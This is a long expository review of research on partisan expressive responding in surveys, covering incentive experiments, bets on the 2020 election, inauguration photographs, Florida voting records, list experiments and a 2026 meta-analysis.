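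Payment can also lead people to report what they think the researchers believe instead of what they believe themselves, and this threat is harder to deal with. Someone who distrusts government statistics may sincerely think that unemployment is far higher than the official rate. If she can earn a dollar for the correct answer, she will probably report the official rate anyway, because she expects the researchers to use it as the answer key.

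Researchers can reduce this problem by asking explicitly what the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported. That doesn't help with a claim like the one about Obama's birthplace, because the people who accept it reject the official sources. Graham and Yair (2022) avoided the problem in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* by letting people bet on future events. Nobody could look up the result, and respondents did not have to guess what the researchers believed, because the event would settle the bet.

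### Bets on a stolen election

After losing the 2020 presidential election, Donald Trump claimed that fraud had decided the result. Polls found that many Republicans agreed, and some commentators suspected that these respondents were only expressing support for him. Graham and Yair tested this with several methods on samples from Mechanical Turk.

The simplest method was to ask for honesty. In September 2021, the researchers asked 5,005 people whether Biden had won only because of voter fraud, on a scale from 0 ("definitely would have won either way") to 1 ("definitely due to voter fraud"). Before the question, one random group read a request to put aside their feelings about the people involved and say what they believed to be true. A second group read the same request and a remark that people sometimes choose answers they do not really believe. Republicans who read neither message averaged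 0.404. The request alone lowered the average by 0.005, and the version with the remark raised it by 0.019. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

The appeal that Prior and colleagues made in 2008 had a larger effect, but the two appeals are not directly comparable. Prior and colleagues promised people a score at the end, whereas Graham and Yair only asked them to be sincere. Republicans may also have been more willing to reconsider an answer they were unsure of, about the unemployment rate, than a belief that an election was stolen.

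The first bet took place at the end of November 2020, when Trump's allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would overturn the election result. Graham and Yair asked 1,049 people who had earlier identified as Republicans who would be president on January 21. They then offered each person a choice between two tickets in a draw for $100. One ticket could win only if Trump was president on that date, and the other only if Biden was. Anyone who had said "Trump" while expecting Biden had a reason to choose the Biden ticket.

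Among those who still identified as Republicans, 26.6% predicted that Trump would be president and 20.9% chose his ticket. So about a fifth of those who predicted Trump seem to have expected Biden. This may be an underestimate, because people answered the two questions moments apart and some may have chosen the Trump ticket just to be consistent.

Graham and Yair used separate random groups for the second bet, in July 2021. The bet was about a rumor that Trump would return to office by the end of August, once proof of fraud emerged. In the group without a bet, 14.9% of Republicans said this would happen. In the group that bet by choosing a ticket for a $500 draw, 14.5% chose Trump's return. When people in the first group then had a chance to bet, 13.8% chose his return. Graham and Yair conclude that more than 90% of the Republicans who predicted Trump's return were sincere.

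That may be too high, since 7.6% of Democrats also predicted that Trump would return, as did 8.3% of Democrats who had to bet. Few Democrats had a partisan reason to say so, and some were probably answering carelessly. If carelessness was equally common among Republicans, it would account for a good part of the 14.9%, and having to bet would not necessarily reduce it.

The stakes were also small. If each draw had one winner, a ticket was worth about 10 cents on average. In Bullock and colleagues' second experiment, 10 cents was enough to cut the partisan gap by more than half, so the bets could have revealed people with only a weak desire to cheer for their side, but not people who valued loyalty to Trump at more than a few cents.

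The bets measure a related belief, not belief in the fraud claim. A person can be certain that the election was stolen and still doubt that any court will put Trump back in office. That person could bet on Biden without having misreported their belief about fraud.

People can answer sincerely and still have doubts. In another of the surveys, the Republicans who blamed fraud for the result were about evenly split between "probably" and "definitely". When Graham and Yair asked the same people again later, those who had answered "definitely" averaged 0.91 on the scale, which is unusually stable. By comparison, Republicans who had been completely sure that millions of people voted illegally in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when another survey repeated that question.

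Betting on future events greatly extends the range of claims that researchers can test with money, though not to most preference labels.

### Two recent experiments that disagree

Economic forecasts suit this method well because people can bet on figures that the government will publish later. Two recent experiments took this approach and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In Matthew Graham's experiment from spring 2025, a $2 bonus for correct predictions did not significantly reduce the partisan gap. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked people to predict inflation over the next year, once before the 2024 presidential election and once after the new president took office. They conclude that paying for accuracy removes about 70% of the partisan gap and that most of the disagreement is "cheap talk", their term for answers that have no consequences for the respondent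 and do not reflect real beliefs.

| | Graham | Rholes and Wabitsch |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April and May 2025 | September 2024 and March 2025 |
| Participants | Over 2,800 from Prolific | 1,000 and 1,017 from Prolific |
| Question | Upcoming figures for GDP growth, unemployment and inflation | Inflation over the next year |
| Payment | $2 for the correct number | Up to $10 a year later, depending on accuracy |
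| Comparison group | No bonus | Flat $4 a year later |
| Measure of the gap | Standard deviations | Distance between the parties' distributions, in percentage points |
| Gap without payment | 0.44 | 8.6 in 2024, 18.2 in 2025 |
| Gap with payment | 0.38 | 2.2 in 2024, 6.1 in 2025 |

Both studies recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers find participants, and Rholes and Wabitsch ran their second wave only weeks before Graham's study. Differences in the type of participant or the political moment are therefore unlikely to explain much of the conflict between their results.

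The measures could explain a lot more. Rholes and Wabitsch use the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two parties' cumulative distributions. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, this is the same as sorting each party's forecasts from lowest to highest, pairing them in order and averaging the absolute differences. Suppose three Democrats expect inflation of 2%, 3% and 10%, and three Republicans expect 2%, 3% and 4%. The differences are 0, 0 and 6, so the distance is 2 percentage points. It comes entirely from one extreme forecast, and the median forecast is 3% in both parties.

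Extreme forecasts were common in the real data. These are the results from March 2025, in percent:

| | Without accuracy payment | With accuracy payment |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' mean | 14.9 | 6.3 |
| Republicans' mean | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Gap between means | 16.5 | 6.9 |
| Democrats' median | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Republicans' median | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Gap between medians | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Payment reduced the gap between the parties' mean forecasts by 58%, but it reduced the gap between their medians by only 38%. Much of the effect therefore came from Democrats making fewer very high forecasts. The medians started much closer together than the means and moved less.

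Payment also reduced disagreement within each party. The middle half of Democrats' forecasts covered a range of 12 percentage points without payment and 3 with it. For Republicans, the range fell from 8 points to 5. The gap between the parties' medians was about a third of the average range without payment and half of it with payment, so it did not shrink relative to disagreement within the parties. This could matter for the comparison with Graham, whose measure is also relative to the spread of answers, depending on whether the standard deviation was calculated for each group separately or for the whole sample.

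Another of Graham's results supports the same conclusion. According to Dolan, Graham also sorted the forecasts by whether people expected conditions to improve, stay the same or get worse, ignoring how extreme each forecast was. On this measure, payment did not change the partisan gap.

An extreme forecast may be partisan cheering or just carelessness. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, an earlier study with the same basic design, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy payments made people try harder, reduced their overestimation of inflation by 3.4 percentage points and reduced overall disagreement by a third. More careful answers would also reduce the Wasserstein distance between the parties, because two samples of widely scattered numbers will usually be some distance apart even if party makes no difference. Political independents have no party to cheer for,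 although some lean toward one, yet in September 2024 their mean forecast fell from 8.4% without payment to 3.4% with it, about as large a drop as among Republicans.

Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, however, because the party that responded to payment changed with the presidency. In September 2024, under a Democratic president, payment made Republicans' forecasts much less extreme and had little effect on Democrats' forecasts. In March 2025, under a Republican president, it reduced the size of Democrats' forecasts by about 9 percentage points and barely affected Republicans' forecasts. It is unclear why Republicans would have been more careless in September and Democrats in March. A more plausible explanation is that people whose party was out of power were exaggerating how bad things would be.

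The payments also differed. Graham's participants earned $2 only if they predicted the correct number. Those who were unsure had little chance of winning with any answer, so they had little reason to give up a congenial one. Rholes and Wabitsch paid more for forecasts that were closer to the actual rate, so participants could expect to earn more by making a wild forecast less extreme. But they had to wait a year for the money, which should have weakened the incentive.

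The questions may have mattered too. Graham asked about figures that the government was about to publish, and people could base their predictions on current conditions. Inflation over the next year depends partly on what the president will do, so people's hopes and fears about the government can influence their forecasts more. Graham also combined inflation with two other statistics. His participants' inflation forecasts were less consistent over time than their other answers, perhaps partly because he changed the wording between rounds of the survey.

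These differences make the conflict smaller than it appears. Rholes and Wabitsch provide good evidence that people whose party is out of power exaggerate their inflation forecasts when they aren't paid for accuracy. The 70% figure is a poor guide to how much typical Democrats and Republicans misreport, because extreme answers affect it so heavily. Graham's result makes it unlikely that most of the gap in short-term economic forecasts is expressive, although he acknowledges that his study cannot rule out small effects. Calculating both measures on both datasets would show how much of the conflict remains.

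### Finding out what the money changes

Comparing paid and unpaid answers cannot separate misreporting from biased reasoning, so two teams have tried to separate them by changing when people learn about the payment or by watching what people do before they answer.

Khanna and Sood published three studies in 2018 in which participants saw data from social science research and had to say which conclusion the data supported. Suppose, for example, that crime fell in 225 of 300 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns and in 105 of 125 cities that didn't. These data count against the ban, because crime fell in 75% of the cities with it and 84% of the cities without it. Someone who compared only 225 with 105 would conclude that the ban worked. A supporter of gun control who gives that answer may have made this mistake, or may have worked out the percentages and disliked the result.

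*Effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* calls the first possibility motivated learning and the second motivated responding. To separate them, Khanna and Sood waited until a randomly chosen group had read the problem before offering them a small payment for accurately reporting what they had learned. The offer came too late to affect their first reading of the data, so if it changed their answers, some people must have understood the unwelcome result and not reported it.

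Payment reduced incorrect congenial answers, and participants showed little bias when they had to recall the data. Khanna and Sood conclude that part of what researchers had taken for biased learning was biased reporting. The result doesn't completely rule out biased reasoning, because participants may have worked through the numbers again once they could earn money.

Participants with a financial reason to report uncongenial results also became more biased when they judged how credible the evidence was. Someone who admits that a study found no benefit from gun control can still decide that it was a bad study. Khanna and Sood compare this to whack-a-mole, because reducing bias in one answer increased it in another, much as Malka and Adelman would expect.

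The political scientists Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar studied an earlier step, when people choose what information to look at. They asked about disputed political topics, including climate change, crime by immigrants and voter fraud in the 2016 election. Some participants could earn money for correct answers, and they could search for information before responding. According to Rholes and Wabitsch, payment reduced the partisan divide in this study by about a third.

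Participants still preferred information that favored their own side when they were paid for correct answers, which helps to explain the rest of the divide. If they had known the right answer and only been hiding it, they would have had little reason to consult such sources once a wrong answer cost them money. Peterson and Iyengar also found partisan divides in records of the same people's ordinary web browsing, where there were no survey questions they could use to express support for their party.

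Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reported the study as evidence that the disagreements are mostly genuine. Two thirds of the divide remained after payment, which fits that reading, although some of what remained could still be cheering. Polarization Research Lab's *Article Summary* raises the further open question of how people justify a wrong answer despite ample evidence against it. If they choose sources that favor their side and trust them, they will expect their answer to earn the payment, and a larger reward would only make them more eager to give it.

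## Tests that do not depend on payment

Paying respondents for accuracy only works for questions with a correct answer, and it can change how people think as well as what they report. Researchers have therefore looked for expressive responding in other ways. Some ask about things that respondents can see for themselves or that appear in official records, and others change the survey so that people have less reason to use their answers to show support for their party.

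### Photographs of two crowds

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that it had drawn the largest audience of any inauguration. Photographs showed a far larger crowd at Obama's in 2009. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) reports a survey of 1,388 American adults conducted over the next two days. Respondents saw an unlabeled photograph of each crowd. Half had to say which photograph had more people, and the other half had to match the photographs to the inaugurations. The table shows the share who answered incorrectly.

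| | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Nonvoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |
| Which inauguration is each from? | 41% | 8% | 21% |

Someone who had heard Spicer's claim but never seen the photographs could sincerely guess that the fuller one showed Trump's crowd, so the 41% includes honest mistakes. That explanation doesn't apply when people only have to say which photograph has more people. Clinton voters and nonvoters rarely got this wrong, which suggests that only 2% or 3% of people choose the wrong photograph by accident. Accidents at that rate leave 12 or 13 percentage points of Trump voters' wrong answers unexplained.

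The most likely explanation is that some Trump voters recognized the photographs and didn't want to contradict his spokesman, Sean Spicer. A few may have answered about the inauguration itself rather than the photographs. Someone who believed Spicer and suspected that the photograph of Trump's inauguration was misleading could have chosen it because they sincerely believed that his inauguration had drawn more people, even though the photograph showed fewer.

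The 15% is also a poor estimate of how many Trump voters are willing to cheer, because only those who recognized the photographs had a reason to. Bullock and Lenz note that Schaffner and Luks thought there would have been more wrong answers if more Trump voters had known about the controversy.

Registering a study's plans before collecting data keeps researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results. Schaffner and Luks had not done this, so Ross and Levy repeated the test more than two years later in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* (2023). Republicans again chose the wrong photograph more often than Democrats, but the difference was smaller than in 2017, possibly because fewer people remembered the controversy.

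Dolan (2024) reports in *Expressive responding* that this second survey, from October 2019, had 1,018 participants. Strong Republicans chose the wrong photograph more often than people who only leaned Republican. People who chose it were also more likely to agree that Obama was the Antichrist. They may have been expressing support for their party with both answers, but some may have been clicking carelessly or enjoying giving absurd answers. Carelessness alone would not explain why Republicans made more mistakes than Democrats.

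Neither survey could detect cheering by Democrats, because the answer that suited them was also the correct one.

### Voting records in Florida

In the spring and summer of 2020, Trump repeatedly said that voting by mail led to fraud. This was awkward for many Republicans in Florida, where Republicans had cast nearly 60,000 more mail ballots than Democrats in 2016. Florida keeps public records of the method each person used to vote, so the political scientists Enrijeta Shino, Daniel Smith and Laura Uribe could ask people how they usually voted and check their answers.

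Good Authority's *Do you usually vote by mail?* (2020) describes a survey that more than 11,000 registered voters completed in late July 2020. About 4,000 of them had voted by mail in both the 2016 and 2018 general elections. In this group, about one in four Republicans, and nearly one in three Republicans who supported Trump, said they did not usually vote by mail. 10% of Democrats and 15% of independents said the same.

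The word "usually" leaves some room for honest disagreement. Someone who voted in person for thirty years and then twice by mail could reasonably say they usually vote in person. An early draft of the study, *The Effects of Elite Cue-Taking* (Smith, Shino and colleagues, 2021), checks for this by looking only at people who had voted by mail in all four statewide elections in 2016 and 2018, including the primaries. If the ambiguity were the explanation, the link with support for Trump should have weakened in this group. But the odds that Trump supporters would deny usually voting by mail were about seven times those of other voters with similar characteristics, compared with about three times in the larger group. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the link became stronger, but it clearly didn't disappear.

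The researchers also checked whether Trump supporters were worse at remembering how they had voted. Among more than 2,000 people who had voted in person in both general elections, Trump supporters were no more likely than others to get it wrong. The errors appeared only where the truth conflicted with what Trump was saying. Dolan (2024), in *Study reveals “lying for Trump” trend among mail-in voters in Florida*, reports that supporters who followed political news closely, and so were more likely to know what he was saying, misreported about 12 percentage points more often than those who paid less attention.

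The survey also asked how people planned to vote that November. Trump supporters who usually voted by mail were more likely than others to say they would vote in person but actually vote by mail again. This is weaker evidence because plans can change. On August 4, three days after the survey ended, Trump wrote that Florida's mail voting was safe and encouraged people there to use it. Some of his supporters may have sincerely planned to vote in person until then.

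Other researchers have tested what people say about the economy and health care against records of their behavior. If Democrats really expect the economy to do better under a Democratic president, they should spend more after a Democrat wins. Bullock and Lenz describe a study of state tax receipts that found this pattern, and a later one that traced it mostly to unusual data from one state in one year. The later study found no such pattern in recent elections, which suggests that people do not fully believe the economic forecasts they give.

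On health care, behavior fits the survey answers better. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to enroll in insurance under the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law. Parents also seem to have their children vaccinated at higher rates when their own party holds the presidency. But behavior can be expressive too, since a Republican could refuse the insurance out of dislike for Obama while knowing what it covers.

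### Letting people say what they want to say first

In *How Robust Is Evidence of Partisan Perceptual Bias in Survey Responses?*, Yair and Huber (2021) used dating profiles to test whether people answer more honestly when a survey gives them another way to express their views.

Nearly 2,300 Democrats and Republicans took part in three experiments in 2017. Each participant saw a photograph of someone of the opposite sex, with a short description that included words such as "friendly" and "runner". Some descriptions also gave the person's party or the candidate the person had supported in 2016. Participants rated how attractive the person was. Before giving the rating, one randomly assigned group could express their political feelings about the person, and another group learned that they could express them later.

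According to Malka and Adelman's summary, Democrats who only rated attractiveness gave Republicans and Trump supporters almost one point less, on a seven-point scale, than people whose politics they did not know, but they did not rate fellow Democrats any higher. Among Democrats who could also express their political feelings, before or after the rating, this bias was 48% smaller. Republicans' ratings did not depend on the person's politics, so there was no bias to reduce, and the evidence for the technique comes only from Democrats.

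Unlike an accuracy payment, this technique doesn't need an answer key, which attractiveness ratings and most preference labels lack. But without a correct answer, the change in ratings is harder to interpret. Suppose a Democrat takes "attractive" to mean attractive as a partner. She may sincerely find a Trump supporter less attractive, whatever he looks like. If the survey asks about his politics before his attractiveness, she may conclude that the second question is only about his looks. She would then rate him higher than if she had been asked only about his attractiveness, but because she understood the question differently, not because the lower rating would have been dishonest.

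Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, used the technique on a task that has correct answers. People classified statements as fact, meaning that evidence could confirm or refute them, or as opinion. Democrats and Republicans often classify opinions they agree with as facts, as a Democrat might with "taxes on the rich are too low". When people could first say whether they agreed with a statement, their classifications became less partisan but no more accurate overall. Prior and colleagues' appeal for accuracy had a similar effect on answers to questions about the economy. If people had known the right classification and hidden it only to show agreement, we would expect accuracy to improve too.

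Another objection is that the extra question may prime people, bringing to mind things they would not otherwise have considered. Asking whether you would get along with a Trump supporter might make you think of one you like and then rate the person in the photograph more highly. Graham and Yair argue that priming is unlikely in their study, because the instructions already covered at length whether people agreed with the statements.

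Both teams also argue, from further analysis of their data, that people had not simply understood the task better, but their experiments were not designed to rule this out. Graham and Yair found that the technique worked better when the extra question matched what people probably wanted to say. Asking whether people agreed helped more for statements of opinion, while asking whether the statement was accurate helped more for statements of fact. This suggests that people want to express something specific and not just vent. But a closely matched question also makes it clearer what the main question is not asking, so a better understanding of the task could also explain the result.

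### Asking people to be honest

The political scientist Adam Berinsky studied two rumors popular with opposite parties, that the Bush administration was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that Obama was a Muslim. In 2012, he asked a random group of respondents to put aside their feelings about people and policies and say only what they believed to be true. In 2014, he told another group that people sometimes claim to believe such statements to say something bad about a politician, and urged them to answer truthfully. The table shows the percentage who said they believed each rumor, using figures from Malka and Adelman.

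| | Without request | With request |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats on September 11, 2012 survey | 22 | 19 |
| Democrats on September 11, 2014 survey | 21 | 20 |
| Republicans on Obama, 2012 survey | 32 | 34 |
| Republicans on Obama, 2014 survey | 34 | 34 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Bullock and colleagues also appealed for accuracy in their 2008 survey, but this did not reduce the partisan gap. The appeal that Prior and colleagues used did reduce the gap in their study.

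Either most people who endorse these rumors believe them, or a request is too weak to stop expressive responding. Someone who enjoys insulting Obama loses nothing by ignoring the request.

Berinsky also tested whether people would change their answers to save time. In 2013, he told some Republicans that they would have to answer five more minutes of questions if they said Obama was a Muslim. He told others that they would have to do so if they said he was not. Some people will give whatever answer lets them finish a survey sooner. Berinsky estimated how many did so from the increase in "Muslim" answers when that answer made the survey shorter. He subtracted this from the decrease in "Muslim" answers when that answer made the survey longer, and treated any remainder as expressive responding.

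When neither answer took extra time, 44.4% of Republicans said Obama was a Muslim. This rose to 47.7% when saying so saved time and fell to 41.6% when saying so took extra time. The increase of 3.3 percentage points was larger than the decrease of 2.8, so there was no sign of expressive responding. The same calculation for Democrats and the September 11 rumor estimated expressive responding at 3.5%.

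These estimates are weak evidence, though. The samples were small, with 430 Republicans and 713 Democrats. If each was divided equally among the three groups, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way for Republicans and 15 for Democrats, so the experiment could easily have missed a good deal of cheering. The calculation also assumes that as many people would falsely reject a rumor to save time as would falsely accept it. Bullock and Lenz add that nobody knows whether five minutes is enough to make cheerleaders stop.

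### Hiding an answer in a list

A list experiment lets people reveal a belief without telling anyone they hold it. Suppose ten people read four statements and say only how many they agree with, and their answers add up to 20. Ten others read the same four statements plus "I believe Barack Obama is a Muslim", and their answers add up to 23. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about three people in the second group agree with the added statement. Nobody can tell which three, because someone who answers "3" could agree with any three of the five.

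Researchers then compare this estimate with the answers to a direct question. If people claim to believe the rumor only to be seen supporting their party, fewer should endorse it when their answer is hidden. Berinsky ran this comparison with 4,770 people in late 2011 and early 2012.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of statements, four on the list | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| Average number of statements, five on the list | 2.40 | 2.14 |
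| Estimated belief that Obama is a Muslim | 37.3% | 4.2% |
| Said so when asked directly | 44.0% | 12.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 6.7 | 8.4 |

The estimates use unrounded averages. The difference was larger among Democrats, who had no partisan reason to spread a rumor about their own president, so something other than opposition to Obama must explain at least their difference. It could also explain the Republicans' difference, which at face value means that 6.7% of them were only expressing opposition to Obama. The cause may be that the direct question in this comparison had no "not sure" option, so people who had no idea had to accept or reject the rumor, whereas in the list they could leave it out of their count.

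Finding no difference between the direct answers and the list would also be hard to interpret. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan ran an unpublished list experiment on the same rumor and found no sign of cheering. Bullock and Lenz give several reasons why the technique could miss it. People may answer insincerely even when their answers are hidden, and the other statements on the list can affect how they respond to the one being studied, for instance by making them angry. People can also misreport in opposite directions. If 7% of Republicans falsely call Obama a Muslim when asked directly, and another 7% believe it but are embarrassed to say so, the direct answers and the list will give the same total.

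List experiments are also poorly suited to expression that isn't meant for an audience, because they hide the answer from the researchers but not from the respondent. Someone who would feel disloyal leaving the rumor out can still count it. Graham and Huber's experiment suggests that people answer political questions mostly for their own satisfaction, although they do know which answers would please their side. In December 2020, the political scientist Elizabeth Connors asked partisans how someone in their party would answer to impress other members. Republicans expected such a person to claim more election fraud than someone who wanted to disappoint those members.

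### Separating misreporting from biased reasoning

The photographs come closest to isolating deliberate misreporting. Bullock and Lenz point out that people do not search their memory to decide which photograph has more people, so they have little opportunity to search it selectively for support for the answer they prefer. Anyone who looked carefully and said the emptier photograph had more people almost certainly knew that the answer was wrong.

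The Florida records show that some people described their voting habits incorrectly, but not that they knew it. In the early draft, the researchers chose to say that voters had "misremembered". In the published version, they wrote that Trump's supporters "were lying" for him. The records are consistent with either explanation. A Trump supporter who tries to recall how he usually votes may think first of his visits to the polling place. That mistake is less plausible for someone who has just voted by mail in four elections in a row, so deliberate misreporting is the better explanation for that group.

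Cheering for a party is harder to distinguish from sincere belief when people have more information to draw on. Shortly before the 2012 election, the government announced a large drop in unemployment. Schaffner and Roche found that Republicans then became more likely to say unemployment had risen. Bullock and Lenz think this was probably cheering, but they acknowledge that the good news could have led Republicans to search their memories for bad news about jobs.

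List experiments and unasked questions avoid part of this problem, because neither gives people a new reason to think harder about the facts. A clear effect would therefore point to misreporting, unless people had understood the question differently. A request to answer as accurately as possible may lead people to reason more carefully, as a payment might, so it cannot separate misreporting from congenial inference. A request to say what one really believes targets misreporting more directly, but it could also make people reconsider what they believe.

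The photographs work so well only because nobody who looks at them could believe the wrong answer. Very few political questions are like that.

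## How much of the partisan gap is expressive, and which answer counts

Estimates of the expressive share of the partisan gap range from zero to about 80% across individual experiments. Matthew Graham's 2026 reanalysis in the *American Political Science Review* combines 44 American studies from 25 articles and preprints, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. The studies' 52 treatments meant to reduce expressive responding, such as payments and requests for honesty, reduced the partisan gap by about a quarter on average.

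Political scientists also disagree about how to interpret that result. Some think the treated answers show what people really believe, while others think the ordinary answers better predict how people will act.

### Putting 44 studies on one scale

Most meta-analyses average published results, which is difficult here because the studies measured different things. Bullock and colleagues compared the parties' average answers, while Prior and colleagues subtracted uncongenial errors from congenial ones. Graham and his assistants therefore collected the original data and scored every study both ways. Having the data also let Graham compare groups of respondents that the original studies had not compared. The choice of measure mattered little, since the two sets of estimated effects had a correlation of 0.91 and almost the same average.

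To estimate the effect on the partisan gap, Graham fitted this regression to each study:

answer = b0 + b1·Republican + b2·Treatment + b3·(Republican × Treatment) + error

"Republican" is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats, and "Treatment" is 1 for people who received the payment, request or other treatment. Answers run from 0 (most favorable to Democrats) to 1 (most favorable to Republicans). This reverses the scale that Bullock and colleagues used, so the gap is now the Republicans' average minus the Democrats'. Here is an invented example with a gap of typical size:

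| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Treated | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

In this example, b0 is 0.40, the untreated Democrats' average, and b1 is 0.19, the untreated gap. Treatment raised the Democrats' average by 0.02 (b2) and lowered the Republicans' by 0.03. The difference between those changes is −0.05 (b3), the effect of treatment on the gap. If treatment had made both parties more pessimistic about the economy by the same amount, b3 would be zero.

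Graham needed a different method for the inauguration photographs because that study had no treatment. He assumed that without expressive responding everyone would have chosen the photograph with more people. For the Florida voting records, he used only people who had voted the same way in all four elections, since they were unlikely to have forgotten how they usually voted.

### What the treatments changed

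Across all techniques, the gap fell by an average of 0.047, from about 0.19 to 0.14. The standard error was 0.007, so the true average reduction is probably between 0.03 and 0.06. Four of the 52 treatments came from studies of a single party, so Graham could estimate the change in the gap only for the other 48. The gap shrank in 39 of those, and 20 of the reductions were statistically significant.

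| Technique | Amount of evidence | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | 23 treatments | About −0.06, a third of the gap |
| Request or pledge to be honest or accurate | 9 studies | About −0.02 |
| Asking the unasked question | 12 studies | About −0.02 |
| List experiment | Few studies | No clear change |

Requests had similarly small effects across studies. Unasked questions had less consistent effects, and only one of the five articles that used them showed a consistent reduction. In one experiment with members of a single party, congenial answers became significantly more common. Unasked questions may help only if they let people express what they wanted to say.

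In Adam Berinsky's list experiment on whether Obama is a Muslim, the list lowered the estimates for both parties, so the gap between them barely changed, from 31 percentage points with the direct question to 33 with the list.

In surveys, requests and unasked questions have average effects about a third as large as payment's. These two techniques would be the easiest to use with preference labels.

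Graham also found that the parties' average answers across all 242 questions had a correlation of 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it. When Democrats' average answer was near one end of the scale, Republicans' was usually near the same end. Graham concludes that expressive responding is a modest part of partisan bias, and that partisan bias is a modest part of what people believe.

The correlation supports this conclusion less strongly than the gap does. It shows that much the same things raise or lower both parties' answers from one question to the next, but it doesn't measure how far apart those answers are. It would be 1 even if Republicans scored exactly 0.19 higher than Democrats on every question.

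### Why a quarter may be too low, and early estimates too high

The estimate of a quarter is an average across treatments that may have been too weak to stop all expressive responding. Some people, like the hypothetical Democrat Frank, still answer to support their party even when a correct answer would earn them money, so Graham says the true expressive share may be higher.

It is hard to say how much higher, because researchers have not shown that stronger treatments work better. Malka and Adelman report that Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar offered either 25 cents or $1 for correct answers on subjects such as climate change and voter fraud. The average gap of 32 percentage points fell by 9 points with the smaller payment and 6 with the larger one. Three experiments have compared payments directly with requests, and payments worked better in only one. Payments can also reduce the gap without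 reducing expressive responding, for example by leading people to report what they think the researchers believe. The one-third reduction therefore isn't a strict lower bound on expressive responding.

The early payment experiments reported larger reductions, of about 50% to 80%. In 2019, Bullock and Lenz suggested that 50% might be a lower bound for questions like those in the early studies. But those studies started from small gaps, between 0.115 and 0.145. Payment for correct answers alone reduced the gap by 0.065 and 0.087 in the two experiments of Bullock and colleagues, and by 0.054 in the data of Prior and colleagues, whose measure is slightly different. These reductions are close to Graham's average of 0.06, so the difference between "half" and "a third" comes largely from the size of the starting gap.

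In their first experiment, Bullock and colleagues kept only the questions on which the unpaid group showed a partisan gap, which may also have raised that experiment's percentage slightly.

The handling of "don't know" answers mattered more. Bullock and colleagues repeated their second experiment with a single question about unemployment under Obama. Malka and Adelman point out that Bullock and colleagues left "don't know" answers out of the unpaid group's average but scored them as neutral in the group that was paid for giving them. If half of each party said "don't know" whether or not they were paid, this difference in scoring alone would make payment appear to halve the gap.

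In the actual data, the gap was 36.6% of the scale without payment. When only correct answers earned money, it was 23.4%, a reduction of 36%, which is close to Graham's average for payments. When "don't know" answers also earned money, it was 14.4%, a reduction of 61%.

The two recent experiments on economic forecasts fall on either side of that average. The partisan gap fell by about 14% in Graham's own experiment, based on figures Dolan reports, and that drop could have been due to chance. Rholes and Wabitsch report a reduction of about 70%, on a measure that is sensitive to extreme forecasts.

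### Who responds to treatment

If people answer expressively out of loyalty to a party, the most loyal should do it most, whether they knowingly misreport or reason their way to an answer they like. Graham tested this prediction by comparing strong partisans, weak partisans and "leaners", who call themselves independents but feel closer to one party.

| | Untreated gap | Change with treatment |
|---|---|---|
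| Leaners | 0.163 | −0.032 |
| Weak partisans | 0.155 | −0.041 |
| Strong partisans | 0.234 | −0.049 |

The reductions grew slightly with loyalty, but the difference between leaners and strong partisans could easily be due to chance. Strong partisans also started with a larger gap, and as a share of that starting gap, the reduction was about a fifth for leaners and strong partisans and about a quarter for weak partisans. Graham's other measure showed no sign of a trend.

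The gap fell by 0.058 among people with no more than a high school education and by 0.044 among people with graduate degrees. The difference is small and uncertain, but both explanations, misreporting and biased reasoning, predict a larger drop among more educated people, because they are more likely to know which answer helps their party.

Graham takes these results as a reason to consider explanations that depend less on party identity. The results may also reflect what the treatments measure. In the model of Bullock and colleagues, a small payment is least likely to change the answers of people with a very strong taste for cheering. Strong partisans could therefore give more expressive answers than leaners even if similar numbers in each group respond to treatment. The test would detect the difference only if the treatments were strong enough to change the most committed people's answers.

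Education is also a rough substitute for political knowledge, since someone can have a graduate degree and pay no attention to politics. Prior and colleagues measured knowledge with a separate quiz and found that payments and appeals reduced bias mainly among people who did well on it. The inauguration photographs show a similar pattern, with a gap between Trump and Clinton voters in choosing the wrong photograph of 9 percentage points among people without a college education and 25 points among those with one. Graham's data cover many more people than these individual studies, but a larger sample doesn't make education a better measure of knowledge.

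The clearest difference was by race. Graham measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far people's answers favored their own party. Untreated white respondents averaged 0.186, and treatment lowered this by 0.057, or nearly a third. Untreated Black respondents averaged more, at 0.279, but treatment lowered this by only 0.019, less than a tenth. If the difference is real, ordinary surveys understate how much more partisan Black respondents' beliefs are than white respondents'.

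Graham compared groups by six characteristics, so one difference of this size could have appeared by chance. Many of the studies also had few or no Black Republicans, so the comparison is largely between Black Democrats and white members of both parties, and some of the difference could come from party rather than race.

The gap also shrank somewhat more among younger people than older ones, but the evidence for this was weak. The reduction did not clearly differ between studies that used representative samples and those that recruited people from Mechanical Turk.

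The data also can't show which topics attract the most expressive answers. The evidence is strongest for the economy, guns, immigration, facts about presidents, minor news events and how people vote, and weakest for COVID-19, dating and the makeup of the parties. But 29 of the 44 studies covered only one topic, and only four used more than one kind of technique. All the evidence on how people vote comes from the Florida records, and all of it on dating comes from Yair and Huber's unasked questions. If dating shows a smaller effect, the reason could be the subject, the technique or the people who took part.

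### The case for the ordinary answer

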